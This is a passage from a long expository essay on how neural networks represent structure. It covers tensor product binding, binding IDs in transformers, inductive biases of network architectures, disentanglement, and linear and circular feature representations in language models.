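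Interference of this kind is a structural assumption of the format, because it makes similar roles easy to confuse. It also has a use, as the circle of months did. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, points out that a network can generalise from one role to a similar one, which it can't do if every role has its own separate group of units. Separate groups also impose a hard limit, since a network with four slots can't store a fifth item. Tensor products fill up gradually. If the roles are random vectors with N entries, the typical interference between two of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 100 entries to 10,000 makes it ten times smaller. (Superposition relies on a similar trade-off.)

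However, simply adding two sentences together brings back Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem with two statements. "Mary sees John and John sees Mary" and "Mary sees Mary and John sees John" both give a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Treating each sentence as a filler and binding it to a further role, such as first clause or second clause, solves this. The table then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries, and every further level of nesting multiplies the size again. With fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of 10, a simple sentence takes 10,000 numbers, a sentence inside another takes 100,000, and one more level takes a million. This is much better than having a unit for every sentence, but deep nesting still requires very large representations.

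The mathematics also doesn't specify which roles to use. One early network that learned the English past tense gave each speech sound a role defined by its neighbours, so that the vowel of "weed" filled the role "between w and d". Smolensky notes that this suited the task. The past-tense ending depends on the verb's last sound, as in the extra syllable of "weeded", the d sound of "buzzed" and the t sound of "bussed". If the roles had been "third sound" and "fourth sound", the network would have had to learn the pattern separately for verbs of each length. The researchers' choice of roles is an ontological commitment in the sense of Davis and colleagues. When a network learns its own format, researchers have to discover which roles it uses.

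### Do the parts do any work?

In Smolensky's diagrams, the filler units and role units are imaginary. The binding units, one for each pair of entries, represent the structure. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin used this to argue against Smolensky. They argued that when a machine writes "Mary sees John" on its tape, it also writes "Mary", and that word can affect what the machine does next. But a network can be in the state for "Mary sees John" without any of its units being in the state for "Mary". They concluded that the absent part can't cause anything, so it can't explain why the network's abilities are systematic.

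The arithmetic supports them up to a point. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is Mary as agent plus John as patient, but it is also exactly

(0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, −0.6) ⊗ (0.8, −0.6).

In this version, the fillers are two mixtures of Mary and John, and the roles are two mixtures of agent and patient. Someone who had only the four numbers would have no reason to prefer one version to the other. Smolensky says that the analyst, and not necessarily the network, performs the operation that builds complex representations from simple ones.

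How the rest of the network uses the matrix can settle the matter. If a later layer multiplies it by (1, 0), the result is Mary's vector in one sentence and John's in the other, so whatever follows depends on the agent. A layer that multiplied by (0.6, 0.8) would respond to a mixture of the two vectors instead. Mallory's condition for relations also applies here, so a division into parts belongs to the network only if some operation uses it.

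Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a network with such operations implements a Classical system. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue that structure can't be the main point of disagreement, because connectionists had made many attempts to put structured representations into networks. This makes the objection about the parts' causal role empirical. One test is to take the state for "Mary sees John", subtract Mary as agent, add John as agent, and change nothing else. If the parts affect the network's behavior, it should now behave as it does for "John sees John".

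### Tensor products in networks that nobody designed that way

Smolensky constructed his vectors by hand. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy and colleagues looked for the same structure in recurrent networks. Some were autoencoders, which compress a sequence into a single vector and then reproduce the sequence from it. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to approximate those vectors by a sum of fillers bound to roles, such as positions in the sequence. With artificial data, the approximations were very close, whether the autoencoder treated the sequence as a line or as a tree.

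A good fit is stronger evidence here than usual that the bindings affect the network's output, because the second half of an autoencoder receives only the vector and must output each item in its proper place. If the vector is a sum of bindings, the second half has to unbind them in some way. But the sum only approximates the vector, and the network might rely partly on what the sum leaves out.

McCoy and colleagues were less confident about sentences, concluding that the existing tasks for training networks to represent them may not be enough to produce robust structure. One likely reason is that many of these tasks can largely be solved from the words alone. A network that doesn't need to separate agent from patient could give both roles the same vector, such as (1, 0). "Mary sees John" and "John sees Mary" would then both have rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which hold no more information than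 the sum of the two name vectors. A network trained to reproduce a sequence can't treat positions as interchangeable in this way, because swapping two items counts as a mistake.

### Binding by matching tags

Because transformers keep a running vector for every token, they can use another kind of binding, which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt describe in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Take the text "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome." In simplified form, their proposal is that the model adds matching tags to the vectors of a name and its attribute:

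Mary + e₁, Paris + a₁

John + e₂, Rome + a₂

To answer where Mary lives, the model selects the city whose tag is paired with e₁. Feng and Steinhardt call the pair (e₁, a₁) a binding ID. Addition failed for "Mary sees John", but it is enough here because the four sums stay at four separate positions. Adding all four sums together would give the same total if Mary lived in Rome and John in Paris instead.

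Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal by intervening on Pythia and LLaMA models. They estimated tag vectors by averaging over contexts with three pairs, then combined the tags in various proportions and put the results into the model's activations. Mixtures of working tags often worked as tags themselves, as did vectors somewhat beyond them on the same line, but random vectors did not. The usable tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region of activation space. The model could reliably distinguish tags that were far apart in this region but had difficulty with tags that were close together.

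The difficulty resembles the leak between overlapping roles. If a query has a dot product of 1 with its own tag and 0.6 with a neighbouring tag, it will also retrieve some of the wrong city. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads make this comparison, since attention scores are computed from dot products.

Their experiments answer much of the objection about causal work. Researchers can change a tag separately, and whether the model can bind names to attributes depends on which vector they use. Random vectors fail, so not every change of this kind works. The names themselves are also present in a way they weren't in Smolensky's matrix, because "Mary" and "Paris" each have a vector at their own place in the text. The text works rather like Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape, with attention reading from it.

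But the tags differ from memory addresses in an ordinary computer, where address 7 is no easier to confuse with address 8 than with address 900. In the language models, tags that are close together are easier to confuse, so the binding is less reliable for some pairs than for others. Matching tags also link Mary to Paris without specifying whether she lives there or was born there, so the relation itself has to come from somewhere else in the model.

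*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that language models retrieve items from such bindings in three ways, not just by position, as researchers had mostly thought. The study tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position, for example as the partner of the third name in the text, worked well near the beginning and end of the context but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models made up for this with two sharper mechanisms. Given "Mary drinks tea" and the question "Who drinks tea?", a lexical mechanism finds "Mary" through the bound word "tea", while a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to "Mary".

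If these models rely heavily on position, one of their roles is something like "third on the list", which, unlike the roles used in grammar or logic, marks a fact's place in a sequence regardless of what the fact is about. A Classical machine would retrieve the tenth fact as reliably as the first. The models do so only to the extent that the other two mechanisms compensate, and their behavior may look more systematic than the mechanisms that produce it.

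### Reading propositions off the activations

If a model binds names to attributes, researchers might be able to recover whole statements from its activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early attempt with two transformers, BART and T5. In one task, a text describes the contents of several beakers and then what happens to them. The researchers turned each possible fact into a short sentence, such as "the second beaker has" followed by an amount and a colour, and used the model itself to turn it into vectors. To identify the second beaker's final state, they averaged the model's activations over the eight tokens that had introduced that beaker and trained a classifier to find the matching sentence. Another task, based on a text game, included relations between two objects.

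The researchers supplied part of the proposition that a correct answer seems to express, "the second beaker has this much of this colour". They chose which eight tokens to read, and that choice already linked the contents to the second beaker. They also made the classifier choose exactly one state for each beaker. A success would show that the activations contain information about the contents, but it would be weaker evidence that the model itself binds those contents to the right beaker.

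In a 2025 paper, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt pursued the same aim with what they call propositional probes, which are meant to monitor the state of the world that a model represents internally. To produce "Mary lives in Paris", a probe has to detect Mary, John, Paris and Rome and also determine who lives in which city, so the quality of its output depends on finding the model's own bindings. To show that the model also uses the proposition, researchers would have to alter the binding and see Mary's reported home change from Paris to Rome.

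*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how much of a scene a model holds in a single vector. Its test texts describe seven boxes, each containing up to three objects, and operations that change the boxes' contents. The researchers trained 100 yes-or-no probes, one for each possible object. They found that the running vector at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B did not encode the state of all the boxes.

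A box holds at most 3 of the 100 objects, so a probe that always predicts "not present" is right at least 97 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore counted only objects that the text mentions, but they warn that even this measure can give high scores to such probes. With 21 objects in the boxes, such a probe would still be right about 18 of them for a full box. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a probe of a different design might have succeeded.

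Even so, the finding counts against the model summing up a whole scene in a single vector, as a tensor product would. It fits better with the evidence on binding, in which the parts stay at separate positions until they are needed to answer a question. The model might then never have a complete description of the boxes, only a way to work out what one box contains when it has to answer a question about it.

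### Drexler's graphs of vectors

Eric Drexler, a researcher on future AI systems, proposes making relations explicit rather than relying on a network to learn to bind them. His "quasilinguistic neural representations" are graphs whose nodes carry vectors, and whose links can carry them too. The vectors serve as words and the graph as grammar. A system would learn these structures through training, keep them in an external store and look them up by similarity. Mary and John would be separate nodes, and the link between them would record who sees whom, so the objection that the parts are missing would not apply.

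This is a proposal about what future systems could or probably will use, and no experiment supports it yet. Drexler expects the format to encourage representations that people can interpret and correct, because separate nodes will tend to have separate meanings. He accepts that this might not happen. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that a graph was about stars and not molecules, but could not understand most of its content.

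## Which assumptions does a network's design build in before training?

Drexler would have designers build nodes and links into a system, but in machine learning, designers usually leave it to training to find useful features in the data. The philosopher David Strohmaier thinks this practice has an advantage for the social sciences, where people disagree about what a family or a group is. In *Ontology, neural networks, and the social sciences* (2020), he argues that networks can avoid more assumptions about what exists than common statistical models can.

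Suppose researchers want to predict children's school results from their family life. To use a linear regression, they must first decide how to code the family, perhaps by the number of parents at home, which may leave out a grandmother who does most of the childcare. A neural network could instead work from the family's text messages and form its own internal features during training. Strohmaier doesn't conclude that networks are neutral. The researchers still have to choose whose messages to collect, and a network's architecture, the way its parts connect, also carries assumptions.

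### Why a learner needs preferences

Even with raw data and a very flexible network, some assumptions would remain, because data don't determine what to predict about cases they don't include. Suppose a learner has to predict whether an office's heating is on in a given month. In the training data, the heating is on in December and January and off in June. Four rules fit these data perfectly but make different predictions for February and July.

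| Rule | December | January | June | February | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | off | on | on |
| B | on | on | off | on | off |
| C | on | on | off | off | on |
| D | on | on | off | off | off |

A learner that works from the circle of months will probably choose rule B, because February is next to January and July is next to June. It gets both new months right if B is the true rule, one right if A or D is true, and neither right if C is true. Averaged over the four rules, it gets one out of two right, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that always predicts the opposite of the nearest known month's answer would choose C and have the same average.

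This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns accuracy on cases outside the training data when every possible rule counts equally. With nine months unseen, 2⁹ = 512 rules fit the three observations, and half of them have the heating on in any given unseen month. In the real world, some rules are far more common than others, and heating follows the seasons. A learner can therefore do better than a coin flip, but only if the rules it favors suit the problem.

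*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) points out that inductive biases can come from many sources besides the architecture, including the training algorithm and any penalty on large weights.

The theorem rules out a learner without assumptions, but it leaves most of Strohmaier's comparison standing, because some assumptions are much weaker than others. Suppose heating use is high in January, falls to nothing in midsummer and rises symmetrically again to December. A linear regression on the month's number m,

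use = wm + b,

will fit a flat line, and more data won't help, because the formula has no way to express a curve. Even a small neural network can fit the curve. Training might favour some other shape at first, but enough data will override that preference. The price is the amount of data. Battaglia and colleagues note that strong inductive biases often let a learner manage with fewer examples, and that cheap data and computing have made it rational to give up this saving for flexibility.

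Many inductive biases are also not ontological commitments. A penalty on large weights favours some rules over others without dividing the world into categories such as diseases or families. Assumptions about which parts of an input belong together come closer to doing so, and the main network designs differ in these assumptions.

### What the main designs take for granted

Battaglia and colleagues compare network designs by what each one treats as an entity, which entities can affect each other, and where it reuses the same rule.

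In a plain layer of the form f(Wx + b), every input number can affect every output number, and each connection has its own weight. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer of the same size, that makes 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights. Battaglia and colleagues call the relational assumptions of such a layer very weak. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way before training would not change how well a network made of these layers learns, because nothing in its design marks two pixels as neighbours.

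A convolutional layer would do badly on the scrambled pictures, because it applies the same small set of weights to every patch. For example, if the weights are −1 and 1 and the input is a single row of pixels, each output is a pixel's right-hand neighbour minus the pixel. The row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge between dark and bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output is 0, 0, 5, 0, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one place can detect it everywhere.

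A convolutional layer is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that the same pattern matters wherever it appears. Both assumptions suit photographs better than scanned forms, where a tick in the top box means something different from a tick in the box below. The layer's output still shows where the tick is, and designers usually add fully connected layers that can use this information, but those layers have to learn separately what each position means.

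Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. Their state after step t is

h_t = f(Wh_{t−1} + Ux_t + b)

where x_t is the current input and h_{t−1} is the previous state. The weights W and U and the offsets b are the same at every step, so the design assumes that the rule of change stays constant. Battaglia and colleagues compare this to a physical process whose outcome doesn't depend on the time of day.

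The design also assumes that everything that matters about the past fits into h_{t−1}, which has a fixed size. If the state holds 1,000 numbers, it holds the same 1,000 whether the network has read ten words or ten thousand. If two different pasts lead to the same state, the network can't distinguish them at any later step.

The direction in which a network reads its input is another assumption. Strohmaier imagines a recurrent network that reads the views of an organisation's leading manager before those of its departments. The manager's view can then affect how the network encodes a department's view, but not the reverse, even if the manager was only deferring to the staff.

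Attention avoids the fixed-size state because each position can draw directly on many others. But it loses their order, since each position receives a weighted sum of value vectors, and a sum is the same in any order. If every word can attend to every other, "sees" receives the same vector in "Mary sees John" as in "John sees Mary", which is the problem tensor products were meant to solve.

Transformers therefore need information about position. One method adds a different vector for each place in the text, so that "Mary" at the start becomes Mary + p₁ and "Mary" at the end becomes Mary + p₃. Most language models also let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This provides some information about word order even without the added vectors, because "sees" can draw on Mary in one sentence and on John in the other. Strohmaier considers transformers less committed than recurrent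 networks because they learn from the data how strongly one item depends on another. Their design still assumes that dot products between pairs of vectors are a good way to calculate that dependence.

Graph networks make entities and relations explicit. The designer supplies the entities as nodes and their possible relations as links, and training determines what passes along the links. Battaglia and colleagues use a solar system as their example. Its centre of mass doesn't depend on the order in which one lists the planets, but a plain network might have to learn this separately for every order, and eight planets have 40,320 of them. For the planets' movements, they propose an update of the form

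x_i′ = f(x_i, Σ_j g(x_i, x_j))

Here g computes the effect of planet j on planet i, the sum combines these effects, and f turns the total into planet i's next state. The network uses the same g for every pair, so it can also run on a system with more planets. Leaving out the link between two moons of different planets builds in the assumption that neither moon affects the other directly.

The graph network is the closest of these designs to the hand-written formats of classical AI, because someone decides what the entities are before training begins, just as INTERNIST's designers decided what counted as a disease.

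### Factors that the data leave open

Ideally, a network would discover the right entities or properties by itself. Pictures of an object, for instance, may differ only in a few underlying factors, such as its size and brightness. A representation is called disentangled if it has a separate number for each factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can, in general, learn such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

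The theorem assumes that a process draws two or more independent random factors z and produces an image x from them. The learner gets only the images. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though changing any single factor of z changes every factor of f(z).

Two factors that follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, show why. Let z₁ be the object's size and z₂ its brightness, both measured in standard units from the average. Their joint density is

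p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many objects is therefore a round cloud, and no pair of axes through it is special. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Squaring and adding these gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the density is the same as before, and u₁ and u₂ are again independent and each follow a bell curve. An object of average brightness that is one unit larger than average has z = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, −0.71), so enlarging an object changes both new factors.

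A second process could draw u₁ and u₂, compute the size and brightness from them, and produce the image. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so even unlimited data couldn't show which process is the real one. A network with one number for size and one for brightness is disentangled if the factors are z₁ and z₂, but entangled if they are u₁ and u₂.

Other distributions aren't round. Two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, so someone could detect the rotation. Locatello and colleagues avoid this by stretching each factor separately into a bell curve, rotating, and then undoing the stretch. The result fills the same square evenly, but with the factors mixed.

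The matrix for "Mary sees John" was ambiguous in a similar way. The operations of later layers could settle which parts the network uses, both there and here. If every later layer read u₁ and u₂ separately, those would be the network's factors, but the world might not vary along them.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods that push a network's numbers towards independence. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength of the push together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed explained the rest.

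They also found no way to recognise a good model without knowing the true factors. Models trained with settings that had scored well on a different data set, by a different measure, matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 54.9 per cent of trials. The experiments used simple images and small networks, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the ambiguity behind them could arise in any network.

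Extra information can remove this ambiguity. If the learner also gets pairs of images that differ only in size, the difference within each pair changes one number in the description that uses z₁ and z₂, but both numbers in the one that uses u₁ and u₂. Locatello and colleagues recommend studying this kind of weak supervision, as well as data that unfold over time. Sparse autoencoders select among possible directions using a different assumption, that only a few dictionary entries are active at once.

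### A network designed around forces

Assumptions can also make a network's parts easier to interpret, provided its designers choose them well. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of data about the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. It had 31 nodes and a link for each of the 465 pairs. It predicted the acceleration of body i as

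a_i = (1/v_i) Σ_j F(v_i, v_j, r_ij)

where r_ij is the displacement between the two bodies, v is a single trainable number for each body, and F is a small neural network. Newton's second law makes acceleration equal to force divided by mass, so this formula gives v the role of mass and the sum the role of total force.

The network learned the masses during training, along with the weights of F, except for the Sun's mass, which the researchers fixed at 1 to set the scale. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average. Errors tended to be larger for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

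The researchers then took F by itself and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The search tested more than 100 million formulas. The one with the best score had the form of Newton's law of gravitation:

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the displacement and r is its length, so dividing by r³ gives a force that falls with the square of the distance. When the researchers replaced the small network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

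Lemos and colleagues stress that the result depended on prior knowledge. Their design and procedure contained all of the following:

- The solar system consists of separate bodies, each with one constant number that serves as its mass.
- Bodies affect each other in pairs, and the effects on a body add up.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law.
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, which is his second law.
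- Only relative positions matter, so the law is the same everywhere in space.
- No direction is special. The researchers encouraged this by rotating the data at random during training.
- Distance and direction are separate inputs, with distance on a logarithmic scale.
- The law is a short formula that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the distance r is available as an ingredient.

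The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and on the two masses, which is a substantial part of Newton's law. But it could only learn this within Newton's mechanics. Since F depends on two bodies and their displacement, the design can't express a force that involves three bodies jointly, or a drag that depends on speed. Finding pairwise forces inside such a network is therefore no evidence that the world contains them. The evidence is how well the network predicts the planets' movements despite the restriction. (A transformer trained on orbits without these constraints predicted them well, but didn't yield Newton's law.)

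The formula also differs from what the network computes. It predicted the orbits more accurately than the network from which the researchers derived it, and they attribute this to the search's strong preference for simplicity. The network had learned approximately Newton's law, and the search removed the discrepancy. Attributing the exact law to the network would therefore mistake an assumption of the search for one of the network's.

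Newton's law was a convenient test because the answer was already known. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes earlier work that used the same general method to find a new formula. The researchers trained a graph network on a detailed simulation of dark matter and encouraged it to use few internal numbers. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures.

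### When a design justifies an interpretation

Lemos and colleagues could call one part of their network a force because they had designed it to play that role. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), the philosopher Phillip Kieval argues more broadly that such design choices help justify treating a network as a scientific representation. By this he means a model that entitles scientists to draw conclusions about its target.

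Some philosophers hold that this entitlement rests on a relation between the parts of a model and the parts of its target, such as similarity. Kieval objects that scientists who use networks normally don't match parts, but simply accept the prediction the network calculates. Other philosophers require only that scientists have good practices for justifying their inferences. Networks do better by this standard, but if any inference from a model's output to the world is enough, almost any predictive device counts as a representation.

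Kieval calls his solution indirect characterisation. Scientists may be unable to interpret a network's internal states one by one, but they can use what they know about the target to restrict what the network may learn. He cites AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers modified the attention mechanism so that estimated distances between amino acids should obey the triangle inequality. For example, if A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be 12 units from C. Kieval thinks that when such a constraint fits the problem, scientists have more reason to believe that the network's representations follow real structure in the target than a generic design would give them.

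He calls this warrant defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn it. The qualification matters because a constraint is only as reliable as the theory behind it. If Lemos and colleagues had trained their network on bodies moving through thick air, it would still have produced equal and opposite "forces" for each pair, and the labels would have looked just as natural. The design couldn't have exposed the mistake, though poor predictions on new data might have.

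By Kieval's standard, a linguist has weak grounds for hoping to learn about language from an ordinary transformer, because its designers built in little linguistic theory. But Kieval describes the network, rather than the scientist, as the user of the representations it learns, so the network could reason with them as surrogates whether or not they teach a scientist anything.

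## Are concepts stored as directions or as curved shapes?

The designers of a transformer choose its operations, such as sums and dot products, but training determines how its activation vectors represent facts about a text, such as that it mentions August or is written in French. The best-known account of how they do this is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space and combine them by addition. If this hypothesis is right, networks have a representation format in the same sense that programs built on rules or frames do, and that format makes some facts easier to express than others.

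### A sum of directions

According to the hypothesis, an activation vector h has the form

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Each a is the fixed direction of one concept, and each z is that concept's strength for the current input. A French text about a chilly day in August might give h = a_August + a_French + 0.6 a_chilly, with a strength of zero for every other concept.

The formula treats concepts as independent, because any strength can change while the others stay the same. This suits "August" and "French", since French texts mention every month, but it suits "August" and "March" less well. A date has only one month, yet the formula allows both strengths to be 1, just as a plain graph allows "parent" links to form a loop.

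The formula also assumes that concepts are added together, so "French" contributes the same vector to a text about August as to one about engines. A single vector can therefore distinguish "Mary sees John" from "John sees Mary" only if the concepts include ones such as "Mary as agent".

Gupta and colleagues tested addition fairly directly using the days of the week. They took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six. If context and day simply add, a new context should move all seven vectors by the same amount. In the plane of the ring, the vectors for any one day were scattered across contexts by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Subtracting each context's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23. Exact addition would have reduced it to zero, so addition is a good approximation here but not exact.

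Finally, the formula assumes that only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input. This sparsity allows a network to store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

### More concepts than dimensions

A vector of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs to represent more concepts than that. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get around this limit by superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

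The smallest useful example has three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. A neuron reads a concept by taking the dot product of h with that concept's direction.

| Active concepts | h | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
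| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the neurons replace negative numbers with zero, the output is perfect when one concept is active. When two are active, the output still shows the right ones, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero, and the output is the same as if no concept were active.

A network that relies on superposition therefore does well only if most concepts are absent from most texts. This structural assumption about the world is reasonable for cricket, enzymes and Arabic, which rarely come up together, but less reasonable for concepts that nearly always come up together.

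### Storing a concept and reading it

Storing three concepts in two dimensions saves only one dimension. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many concepts can fit in a given number of dimensions. They split the hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that h is a sum of directions, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a probe vector b whose dot product with h gives the concept's strength, up to a small error.

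Suppose there are m concepts, at most k of them are active at once, and h has d numbers. If the network may use any method to recover the strengths, classical results show that it is enough for d to be about

k log(m/k).

If it has to recover each strength with a dot product, about k² log m is enough, and the network needs at least about

(k²/log k) log(m/k).

These expressions leave out constants, some of which depend on the error one is willing to accept.

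The square comes from interference. A neuron that reads one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept. To keep the total error below ε, each of these k contributions has to be below about ε/k. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, so d has to be about k²/ε². The factor log m comes from keeping the overlap small for every pair.

With a million concepts and ten active at once, k log(m/k) is about 115 and k² log m is about 1,400. With a hundred active at once, they are about 920 and 138,000. Increasing the number of concepts from a million to a trillion, with k fixed, only doubles k² log m. So a network needs little extra capacity to add concepts, but much more to have many of them active together.

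Linear accessibility might still be worth the extra dimensions because it makes concepts quick to read. A neuron needs only one dot product to read a concept, whereas the classical method has to solve an optimisation problem to find the set of strengths with the smallest total size that would produce h. Garg and colleagues quote Elhage and colleagues' point that the next layer could not pick out a concept in a single step if the network stored it non-linearly. A network may thus spread its concepts out for the same reason that a rule-based program keeps an index, which is to provide what Davis and colleagues called a medium for efficient computation. The offset and threshold of a real neuron don't reduce the number of dimensions much.

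The direction used to store a concept can also differ from the one used to read it, as in Smolensky's tensor products. Garg and colleagues prove that concepts can still be readable when all their storage directions nearly coincide, provided each concept's probe vector is nearly at right angles to every other concept's storage direction. (This requires long vectors. If all the storage and probe vectors have length one, the result is the familiar arrangement, with a single direction per concept and different concepts nearly at right angles.) A researcher who has trained a successful probe therefore hasn't necessarily found the direction to add in an intervention.

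These are theorems about what is possible, so they don't show that any language model stores its concepts this way.

### Some concepts, or nearly all?

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many concepts as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all concepts this way.

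There is good evidence for the weak version. Besides the directions for "he" and "she", Engels and colleagues list earlier findings of directions for the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements, and the latitude and longitude of places. The essay accepts the weak version but argues that a long list of successes gives little support to the strong one. Researchers who look for directions will find the concepts that have them, and can easily assume that other concepts have them too.

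The strong version would fail if a network had knowledge that no activation vector represents, since even a complete catalogue of directions would leave that knowledge out. The essay borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player probably has some inner representation of the board. But if the player also needed an inner representation of every rule, and another of how to apply it, the representations would never end. At some point the system must just behave correctly, without consulting another representation. A network's knowledge of how knights move might consist of many small computations that produce legal moves, with no vector that represents the rule.

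The strong version could also fail because some concepts have vectors but no direction of their own. The standard candidate is the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle.

### Circles for days and months

Two directions aren't enough to describe the months, because the strengths along them aren't independent. On the circle, one axis runs from June to December and the other from September to March, and every month is a sum of the two with suitable strengths. If the first strength is 1, the month is December and the second has to be 0. Turning the axes to another angle doesn't remove this dependence.

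Engels and colleagues use this to define when a feature really has several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together, and irreducible if no rotation does. A place's location might split into latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breed might split into one direction per breed, with no two active together.

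Engels and colleagues then searched GPT-2 for irreducible features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activation vectors into entries from a learned dictionary, and sorted similar entries into 1,000 groups. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by irreducibility. The researchers found few other such features that they could interpret. They don't know whether these features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the search. The circles are therefore clear exceptions to the strong hypothesis, but nobody knows how many other exceptions exist.

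To test whether models use the circles, they intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered calendar questions. In the vector at the month's name, they moved the point on the circle to a different month and set everything else to its average over all the questions, so that only the circle could indicate the month. They ran 1,584 of these tests for months and 294 for days. In the early layers, the change affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other month. They also moved Mistral's weekday vector to points across the plane, both inside and outside the ring, and the pattern of answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

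These experiments show that the model can get the month in the question from the plane of the circle, but Llama-3.1-8B then finds the answer by adding 6 + 8. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum, 14, on several circles, with periods that include 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 and 4 are at the same point because they have the same last digit, but circles with longer periods can separate them. Just 28 neurons in one layer do the addition, in groups that each handle one period.

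The researchers could change the model's answer by rotating the points on these circles, for example changing a sum from 7 to 6 so that the model answered June instead of July. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do this, which suggests that other parts of the vector matter too. So Llama seems to reason about months with circles, but these circles fit decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

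### Beliefs on a curve

There are only twelve months, so they are a poor test of whether a network uses the space between its points. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied smoothly varying quantities in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely followed the bell curve. The researchers describe this as a belief about the curve's mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread.

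Activation vectors for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation held at 100, lay on a smooth, strongly curved line. Vectors for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, formed a second curved line.

The bend affects how well interventions work. The usual way to steer a model from one belief to another is to subtract the first belief's average vector from the second's and add a fraction of the difference. This moves the vector along a straight line, which cuts across the bend. On the circle of months, for example, the point halfway between January (0.87, 0.5) and May (−0.87, 0.5) is (0, 0.5), which has the same angle as March but is only half as far from the centre as the months are. When Sarfati and colleagues steered Llama in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but were spread far too widely. When they followed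 the bend instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

Reading the mean is easier than changing it. Probes that chose among nine possible means were right 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 got worse the further along the curve they applied it. So dot products can recover the mean at every point on the curve, but no single direction works for the whole range.

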